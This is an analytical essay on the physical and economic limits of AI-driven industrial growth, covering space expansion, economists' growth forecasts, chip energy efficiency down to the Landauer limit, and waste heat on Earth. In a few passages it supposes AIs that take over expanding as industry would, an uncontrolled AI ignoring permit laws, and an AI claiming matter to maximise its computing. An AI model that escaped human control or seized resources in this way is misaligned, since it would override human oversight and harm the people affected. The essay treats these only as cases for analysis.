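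Computing is a good candidate to move because its results weigh nothing. Billions of AI researchers could run on chips in space and send drug designs back to the Earth. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to arrive from the Moon and between about 14 and 31 minutes from the middle of the asteroid belt. The delay from the asteroid belt hardly matters for a month of research, but it rules out steering a robot on the Earth. Moving computing would relieve the Earth only if computing produced much of the waste heat there. If most of the heat came from making goods for people, the factories would have to move too, and somebody would have to ship the goods back.

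Shulman also gives two reasons why the move might begin before Earth is full. People may prefer to keep the oceans empty and pay for industry in space instead. States may race for territory. An industry that doubles 12 times in a year grows 4,096-fold, so a country with a one-year lead could have robots all over the Moon and asteroids before its rivals started. The lead could become permanent, because rivals that caught up in technology would find the resources taken. A government that expected this would have good reason to start early, even while land and power were cheaper on Earth.

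Shulman thought it more likely than not that a transition broadly like this would begin within 20 years. He did not consider AI takeover the most likely outcome, but he thought AIs that did take over might expand in much the same way. The difference for people on Earth would be whether anyone kept the heat within limits.

### Temporary limits

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up Shulman's argument in another interview with 80,000 Hours. He says humanity could capture a thousand times as much energy as it does now without leaving the Earth, and a billion times more than that in space. The first increase would bring the total to 20,000 TW, or 12% of the sunlight reaching the planet, and the second to about 5% of the Sun's output. On this view, the Earth limits growth only until industry can expand beyond it.

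*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times today's primary energy. That figure counts all the light, so panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would need five times the area to deliver the same power. The paper also argues that materials are unlikely to run out early, since people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and silicon, and there are few if any examples of a valuable mineral running out. But in the past people had decades to find new deposits and substitutes, and an industry that grew a hundredfold in a few years would have much less time.

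Even if the Earth limits industry only temporarily, reaching that limit could do permanent harm. MacAskill expects the environment to suffer in an industrial race, and says that countries might eventually heat the planet by using so much energy. They could agree to hold back, or put up mirrors to reflect sunlight away. The danger depends on how long industry on the Earth keeps growing before industry in space can take over. If that took ten years and industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold, enough to use up all the room for growth that MacAskill thinks the Earth has.

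### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement about where an AI would build, and whether it would ever need so much room, comes down to five questions.

- How much computing can a watt buy? If chips and software become efficient enough, an AI could do all it wanted with a small share of the Earth's energy, unless its aims were open-ended.
- How much heat can the Earth shed while people can still live on it? The answer sets the point at which Shulman's industry would have to start moving.
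- How fast can automated industry double, on the Earth and away from it? If it doubles monthly, the Earth could fill before anyone has built much in space. If it takes ten years, governments would have decades to respond.
- What does it cost to launch a kilogram? A low enough price would send computers into orbit while the Earth still had plenty of room.
- What can the Moon supply? Factories there that made only metal frames and solar panels would still need chips from the Earth. If they could also make chips and copies of themselves, industry in space could grow without further launches.

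## The view that growth would stop well short of planetary scale

The industry Shulman describes would collect 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Many people doubt that any industry will come close to that. Some point to the finite supply of energy, and others point to how slowly past inventions raised output. If they are right, an AI's computing would stay well short of planetary scale.

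### Energy use cannot grow for ever

World energy use grew by 2–3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy projects growth of 2.3% a year, a rate he uses because it increases energy use tenfold every hundred years. Energy use would rise from 18 TW today to about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200. It would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after roughly 400 years, and the Sun's whole output after 1,300 years. Another 1,100 years of growth would require the output of every star in the Milky Way, which is impossible, since even light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Fusion would not make this growth sustainable, because the waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

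Murphy means this to illustrate where extrapolation leads, and he expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, perhaps within decades. Fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible, and people can burn them only once.

An economy might keep growing after its energy use levels off if people get more value from each joule, as they have been doing by about 1% a year. But electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light, so Murphy expects these gains to run out too.

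Growth could then come only from things that need hardly any energy or material, such as counselling or trade in fine art. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year. They would then be 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would cost almost nothing, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, since one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must eventually stop falling, and that the whole economy then stops growing.

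The conclusion follows if there is such a minimum share, but the argument does not establish what the minimum is. Murphy uses 25% as an example and calls the number arbitrary. With that minimum, the economy would double once more, over about 30 years, and then stop growing. With a minimum of 1%, it would grow fiftyfold over 170 years.

Energy limits the scale of computing more than money does, and the energy limit is very high. Growth of 2.3% a year would raise the world's energy use to 1,730 TW, one percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, in a little under 200 years. Murphy expects growth to stop earlier because of the end of fossil fuels and damage to ecosystems. He also says that nobody has identified a new source of energy in 50 years, but an industry that ran on sunlight could grow by adding panels.

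### Near-zero growth on a cosmic timescale

In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) reaches a similar conclusion through several arguments. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would reach the ultimate limits of physics in about 250 years. He also adapts a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and if it continued at that rate for 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support as much economic activity as one person does today. Growth must therefore fall almost to zero "relatively soon, on a cosmic timescale".

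Vinding also suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and has since doubled three times, but growth has slowed to about 3%. Before then, growth had generally sped up as the economy doubled. He thinks the chance that growth has peaked is too large to ignore, though he doesn't claim that it probably has, and he allows that growth could speed up again before it stops.

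Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds nearer-term evidence: scientific progress seems to have slowed, the world's fastest supercomputers have fallen behind their earlier trend, and many machines are close to their maximum efficiency. He also wrote that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but it has since grown enormously. He is right about efficiency, but that only limits how much each solar panel can produce, and factories can still make more panels.

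A limit that is close on a cosmic timescale can still be far off on a human one. Vinding's argument rules out the 200 doublings that his 3,000 years would contain, but it leaves open the first seven, which are more than enough to go from 20 TW to 1,730 TW.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The economists argue that growth would be limited even if nothing ran out, because most products require many different tasks and the scarcest one, which they call a weak link, limits the total. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American income per person still grows by about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

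Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes substitution difficult. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer is about a third, and automating all of it would raise output by 19%. Even at 95%, output would rise only 3.6-fold. At 100%, the formula gives no limit at all.

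The result is sensitive to σ. If it were 0.75, automating the same third of the economy would more than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, letting automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Since infinite income is impossible, that result shows only that the model has no built-in limit on growth once machines can do everything.

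The estimates of past automation are the least reliable part of this work. Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and when. In their baseline for private business, machines improve at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

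### What economists forecast

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both forecasts use the same formula and differ because of the numbers put into it. Acemoglu judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. He was judging the AI of 2024, so his estimate is weak evidence about the effects of a superintelligence.

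For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and his co-authors surveyed 69 economists from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any factory. They gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 under it was only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

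Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a baseline.

This limit depends on people remaining necessary. In the survey's rapid scenario, the economists expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. If machines could also do those people's jobs, the limit would disappear, as it does in Shulman's account and in models of full automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises two related objections to Jones and Tonetti. The first is that companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, while the model spreads new ideas across all tasks. The second is that AI systems that act as workers could multiply much faster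 than people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

These forecasts mostly concern the American economy, and energy use usually grows more slowly than output. But they give a rough idea of how long world energy use would take to reach one percent of the Earth's sunlight if it grew at the same rates.

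| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 20 TW to 1,730 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | World energy use in 2025 | 265 |
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast | 180 |
| 3.5% | Their forecast with rapid AI progress | 130 |
| 10% | The level Moll and Imas think extremely unlikely soon | 47 |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor's minimum for 2040 | 17 |

Data centres can grow faster than the economy for a while, as they are doing now, but in a slow-growing economy the money for that would have to come from other spending.

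### What slows construction now

Some of the surveyed economists pointed to a more immediate limit, the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. The boom in data centres has already strained their suppliers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that investment had climbed sharply and pushed up the price of memory chips. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority (December 2026).

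The IEA's November 2026 outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable, also lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Gas turbines were also scarce in the spring.

The Earth has enough energy and ore, but there are too few factories, cables and skilled workers. Turbine, memory and packaging plants are expensive and slow to build, and a manufacturer that doubts the boom will last has little reason to add one. Money and a few years would ease all three shortages. Automated labour could shorten the building work, but some steps would still be slow, because concrete needs time to harden and a silicon wafer spends months going through a chip factory.

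Grid connections require both equipment and permission, because new power lines cross other people's land. Permits depend entirely on law. A robot workforce would not speed up public hearings, but a government that wanted to build quickly could abolish them, and an AI outside anyone's control could ignore them.

### Space as an excuse

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker, author of *More Everything Forever*, thinks talk of limitless growth is already doing harm. In *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies*, an interview with Takver, he calls it "a more insidious form of climate denial". Its proponents accept that the climate is warming but say that a future AI, or a move into space, will solve the problem. Becker's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has suggested that a superintelligence could solve climate change, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,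 who would rather build the AI first because he expects the world to miss its climate goals anyway. Becker also says that Elon Musk's company xAI has powered a data centre in Tennessee with gas plants that had no permits.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and Blue Origin, argues for expanding into space because, if energy use keeps growing at today's rate, humanity would need all of the Earth's sunlight within a few hundred years. Becker tells Takver that the arithmetic is right, but that growth will have to stop long before then. He also points out that anyone able to make Mars habitable could repair the Earth's climate far more easily.

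Becker's argument is a strong objection to burning gas today on the promise that future technology will fix the problem, because technology nobody has built is a poor reason to give up on solar power, which is already cheap. It is weaker as a forecast. Becker says that nobody will build a godlike AI and that commercial fusion is probably 40 years away or more. If he is wrong about the AI, his estimate for fusion may be too long, since it assumes that people will do the research.

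### What would favour each side

Current productivity figures cannot show which side is right, because both sides would expect small effects while people still do most of the work. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects from AI by mid-2026. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure of American labour productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, that rose just 0.2% in a year.

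Construction times would be more informative. The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI kept improving for another decade and a power station or chip factory still took as long to build, with as many people on site. It would be weaker if companies began to open mines and factories that ran almost without staff, especially if those factories made most of the parts for the next ones. Growth in world energy use of 5% or 10% a year would be evidence against the sceptics that is hard to dismiss, but it would come late.

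The share of income paid as wages is another way to test this view. In Jones and Tonetti's model, nearly all income eventually goes to workers if some tasks always need people, because labour is then the only thing still scarce, but to the owners of the machines if machines can do everything. The owners' share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. That fits the second outcome slightly better, but in the slower of the two simulations, growth is almost the same under both outcomes for 75 years.

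## How much computation a watt can buy

The amount of computing an AI can do depends on its power supply and on how much its machines compute with each joule. The arguments for slow growth mostly concern the power supply, but efficiency could matter just as much. If chips became a million times more efficient, today's data centres could do as much computing on their 55 GW as present chips would do on 55,000 TW, which is nearly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

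An AI with a fixed amount of work could therefore need a far smaller industry. One with open-ended aims would still have reason to use all the available power, because each extra watt would provide more computation than before.

### Today's chips

The usual unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Dividing a machine's power by its FLOP per second gives the energy it uses per FLOP. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, describes a current server with eight graphics processors that performs 30 × 10^15 FLOP per second on about 12 kilowatts.

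12,000 W ÷ (30 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 4 × 10^-13 J per FLOP

That is 0.4 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The newest hardware uses less energy per FLOP. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors at 700 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which works out to 0.14 pJ per FLOP for the whole site.

Both figures are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Longer numbers are more precise but take more energy. The same site would use 0.63 pJ per FLOP on 16-bit numbers and 0.07 pJ on 4-bit ones, which are precise enough for some AI work.

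These are also peak rates, and processors often sit idle while they wait for data. NVIDIA projects that Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation on one large model, although the energy per FLOP has fallen only about threefold. Faster memory and better links between chips can therefore matter as much as more energy-efficient arithmetic.

### The brain as a comparison

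A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing it with a chip requires estimating how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do the same tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks 10^15 would more likely than not be enough with the right software. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

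The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is an estimate of the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signals and how its connections change. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with a billion calculations per second, which implies between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells imply between 10^16 and 10^20. Carlsmith gives these higher numbers little weight because the networks may do much more arithmetic than the task needs.

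If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it uses 0.02 pJ per FLOP, making it 20 times as efficient as the eight-processor server and seven times as efficient as the Rubin site. At 10^13 FLOP per second it would be less efficient than either, and at 10^17 it would be about 700 times as efficient as the Rubin site. Researchers often call 10^15 FLOP per second one human-brain equivalent, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether today's chips are already more efficient than a brain.

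### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system cannot fall. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. After a computer resets it to 0, it has only one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.693. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q ÷ T, so

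Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The server's 0.4 pJ is about 140 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but this overstates the gap because one FLOP erases many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, and the circuit also discards many intermediate values. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 8n² erasures for the most efficient of several circuits that multiply n-bit numbers, or 128 for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit ones. The Landauer limit for that 8-bit multiplication is 1.5 × 10^-18 joules, and the Rubin site uses about 100,000 times as much.

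Reliable chips need a margin above the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. An energy barrier keeps a stored bit from flipping, and the chance that random heat pushes the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(-E ÷ kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physics of computing, points out that a switch at this limit would be either useless or infinitely slow. Reducing the chance to one in 10^15 takes a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times the limit, and ordinary chips lose most of that energy whenever they switch. Dividing 100,000 by 50 leaves room for roughly a 2,000-fold improvement, before counting the energy lost in the wires.

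### How far ordinary chips can improve

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, did count the wires. They worked with the research group Epoch AI, and CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. Their formula for the energy of one FLOP adds two costs:

(energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

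Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit FLOP takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches and that each switch charges at least one wire. The energy used to charge wires is hard to reduce because their capacitance per metre, which determines how much charge they take, has barely changed in 15 years. Lower voltages would help, but transistors leak and make errors if the voltage falls too far. They drew values at random from a range for each quantity and obtained a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. That is about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip when they wrote.

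If the energy per FLOP rises with the square of the number of bits, the limit for 8-bit arithmetic is about 0.00085 pJ per FLOP, and the Rubin site uses about 170 times that much. The efficiency of graphics processors has been doubling about every 2.7 years, which would close the gap in 20 years. After that, twice as much computing on such chips would take twice as much power.

The estimate may be too optimistic, because it covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 pJ, so fetching an 8-bit number takes 40 pJ, a hundred times the energy of one FLOP on the server. Designers therefore have to reuse each number many times or bring the memory much closer. The estimate may also be too pessimistic, since it leaves out analogue, optical and reversible machines, which a superintelligence might use.

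### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Most ordinary operations lose information. If an AND gate gives 0, its two inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Applying the gate again restores all three.

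The drawback is that intermediate results pile up in memory. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can clear them without erasing by copying the answer and then running the whole computation backwards. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the computation's history.

A computer can save memory by keeping only some of its intermediate states and recomputing the others. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out when recomputing is worth the extra energy. A computer that has room for S saved states and erases nothing can reach at most step 2^(S−1) if it must also remove its intermediate states by running steps in reverse. Room for one more saved state doubles the number of steps it can advance but nearly triples the number it must run.

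For long computations, they found that the plan using the least energy alternates blocks of reversible steps with single erasures. Suppose the memory holds four saved states and an erasure uses as much energy as eight reversible steps. The best block then advances the computation by four steps. Computing them and cleaning up takes nine reversible steps, and the erasure adds the equivalent of eight more, for a total of 17, or 4.25 per step of progress. A computer that erased every old state would use the equivalent of nine per step. If an erasure used less energy than one reversible step, erasing every old state would be the best plan.

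#### Slower chips, and more of them

Reversible logic saves little energy unless the circuit also recovers its electrical energy. An adiabatic circuit does this by moving charge gradually and returning most of the energy to the power supply. The energy it loses per operation is roughly proportional to its speed, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much. If the circuit erases a bit, however, it loses as much energy as an ordinary circuit does when it switches, which is far more than the Landauer limit.

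To cut its power use tenfold in this way without doing less computing, an AI would need ten times as many chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At these recent prices, nine extra chips would cost $270,000 and save about $2,700 in electricity. Slow chips would make sense if automated factories made them very cheap, or if an industry ran out of power or places to shed heat before it ran out of materials.

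Slowing a computation down saves energy only up to a point, because errors accumulate with time and correcting them means erasing bits, which uses energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that some intermediate speed therefore uses the least energy. Suppose that an operation taking time t loses a ÷ t of energy to friction and uses b × t to correct errors. The total is lowest when t is √(a ÷ b), where it equals 2√(ab). Better hardware can reduce a and b, but the minimum stays above zero for any machine that has both friction and errors.

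#### Machines built so far

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, but none has led to a commercial product. It attributes this to the inductors, which store the returned energy between clock cycles and lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors would lose less, but they have to stay very cold. One layer of them could be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, while a high-end AI processor would need hundreds.

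Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip built by the British company Vaire. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that, based on the company's early tests, its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. That saving is equivalent to about three years of ordinary progress. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, said in a 2014 interview quoted by Carlsmith that fully developed reversible computers would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. A superintelligence might manage to build them, but nobody has yet shown that such machines could be both efficient and cheap.

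### The ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any object can compute. An object with energy E needs at least πħ ÷ 2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Converting all its mass into energy would give 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits.

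This is only a theoretical limit. To reach it, the laptop's matter would have to become radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second if it stored a bit on each atomic nucleus. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, that kilogram would give off 29 million TW of heat, or 170 times the sunlight reaching the Earth. Heat would stop a practical computer long before it approached Lloyd's speeds. His formula is based on the energy a computer contains, not the energy it uses up, so it sets no limit on how much computation a watt can power.

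### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin. Refrigerating a computer on Earth would cancel that saving, because pumping heat Q from a cold temperature C to a warm temperature W takes at least Q × (W ÷ C − 1) of work, which brings the total back to at least the limit for the warm temperature. A computer in deep space could shed its heat to much colder surroundings, though a colder radiator has to be much larger.

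Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation could do far more computing by waiting. Radiation left over from the early universe fills space at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature near 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. To maximise its computing, a civilisation might therefore collect resources early and then aestivate, or lie dormant through the warm era. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody has seen any aliens.

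"That is not dead which can eternal lie" argues that a civilisation could get more computation from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool. This would hold even with reversible computing, because a reversible computer still has to correct errors, and erasing them takes less energy at lower temperatures. But waiting works only if the civilisation cares about the very distant future, can stop its own members from using the saved energy, and can defend that energy from everyone else.

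Bennett, who invented the method for running computations backwards, and his co-authors dispute the physics. They say that the resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of data at any time, whatever the temperature of space. For example, an engine that runs on the temperature difference between a hot object and a cold one can move entropy from a computer's memory into the cold object. The engine can run until the two objects reach the same temperature, without having to release heat into space.

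On this account, waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. The reply is convincing for the nearly perfect engines it assumes, but an ordinary solar-powered computer that radiates its heat into space does lose what it might have gained by waiting. In both accounts, though, a civilisation that wanted the most computing would take control of resources early, so an AI that planned to wait would still have a reason to claim the matter around it.

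### What 6 PW would run

If automated industry on Earth grew until it could supply 6 PW for computing, about 300 times the world's present primary power, an equal share for each of eight billion people would be 750,000 watts. The number of human-brain equivalents this power could run depends on the efficiency of the machines. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per brain equivalent and 8-bit arithmetic.

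| Efficiency | Energy per FLOP | Power per human-brain equivalent | Number on 6 PW | Number per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-processor server | 0.4 pJ | 400 W | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1,900 |
| Rubin site | 0.14 pJ | 140 W | 4.2 × 10^13 | 5,300 |
| Human brain | 0.02 pJ | 20 W | 3.0 × 10^14 | 37,500 |
| CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues | 0.00085 pJ | 0.85 W | 7.0 × 10^15 | 880,000 |

At 20 watts each, the power a brain uses, Shulman's million watts per person would run about 50,000 human-brain equivalents. This is higher than the table's 37,500 only because he assumes more power. He also assumes machines as efficient as a brain. At the Rubin site's efficiency, a million watts would run about 7,000. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times as many as a typical employee works.

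The estimate of the brain's computation makes more difference than the choice between these two power supplies. If matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP per second, 6 PW would run only 19 human-brain equivalents per person on the eight-processor server. If it takes 10^13, the same power would run nearly 190,000. Machines as efficient as the brain would run 37,500 per person under either estimate, because that figure is calculated from the brain's 20 watts, not its FLOP per second.

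An AI that needed only a fixed amount of computing could use much less than 6 PW. Running one human-brain equivalent for every living person would take 3.2 TW on the eight-processor server, about as much electricity as the world now generates. At the CMOS limit it would take 7 GW, an eighth of what data centres already use. At that efficiency, each additional gigawatt would run more than a billion more human-brain equivalents.

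## How much heat the Earth can shed

All of those gigawatts end as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter. Industry on the ground that releases new heat can therefore grow only until the planet reaches the highest temperature that people, or machines, can tolerate.

### The energy balance

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of an ideal black surface radiates:

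F = σT⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a surface that gets 1% hotter radiates about 4% more.

The 173,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the Earth averages 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) over the planet's whole surface. The Earth reflects some of this and absorbs 239 W/m², or 122,000 TW in all. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) use the 239 W/m² figure in *The Runaway Greenhouse*.

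A black ball with no atmosphere would radiate 239 W/m² at 255 K, or −18 °C. The Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb most of the infrared from the ground, and much of the radiation that reaches space comes from colder air higher up, so the ground has to be warmer than 255 K for enough heat to escape.

### Warming from added heat

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat added heat as an extra Q watts per square metre that the Earth must radiate on top of what it absorbs from the Sun. If nothing else about the climate changes, the surface warms by

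ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 239)^(1/4) − 1]

However, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, includes these feedbacks. Goldblatt and Watson give a value of about 3 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A doubling traps roughly 3.7 W/m², so each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C.

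| Added heat | Per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with a sensitivity of 3 °C (1.5–4.5 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C (0.02–0.05) |
| 1,200 TW | 2.4 W | 0.7 °C | 1.9 °C (1.0–2.9) |
| 6,000 TW | 12 W | 3.5 °C | 9.5 °C (4.8–14) |
| 20,000 TW | 39 W | 11 °C | 32 °C (16–48) |

People use 20 TW today, and 1,200 TW is about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. 6,000 TW (6 PW) would run thousands of human-brain equivalents per person. The last row is only an illustration, because climate sensitivity describes modest changes from today's climate, and at 20,000 TW the oceans might not survive.

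Life would be in danger much earlier. Balbi and Lingam cite simulations in which rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and an estimate that 12 °C would make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, reaching those levels of warming would take about 3,800 TW and 7,500 TW of heat. Without feedbacks, it would take 10,500 TW and 21,600 TW.

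Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations for 2100. For 1.2 W/m² of heat added over the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a weak test because the formula is for the whole planet, and winds carry much of a region's heat elsewhere.

### Why fuel matters more than heat today

Data centres now draw about 55 GW, or 0.0001 W/m² averaged over the Earth's surface. That heat would eventually warm the Earth by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam put the heat trapped by greenhouse gases from human activity at 2.7 W/m², which is about 25,000 times the heat from data centres.

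The fuel that powers a data centre has a much larger effect. Burning enough natural gas to produce a kilogram of carbon dioxide releases about 18 million joules. While that kilogram stays in the air, it traps heat at a rate of a little under one watt. After about eight months it has trapped as much heat as the burning released, and much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. A data centre that switches from natural gas to solar power stops causing nearly all of its warming, although its servers give off as much heat as before.

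Heat from all human energy use averaged 0.028 W/m² worldwide in 2005, about 1% of the effect of greenhouse gases, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*. But it was 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe, up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide. In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, Flanner (2009) found no clear continental warming in simulations of present heat levels or those projected for 2040. One scenario for 2100 warmed continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

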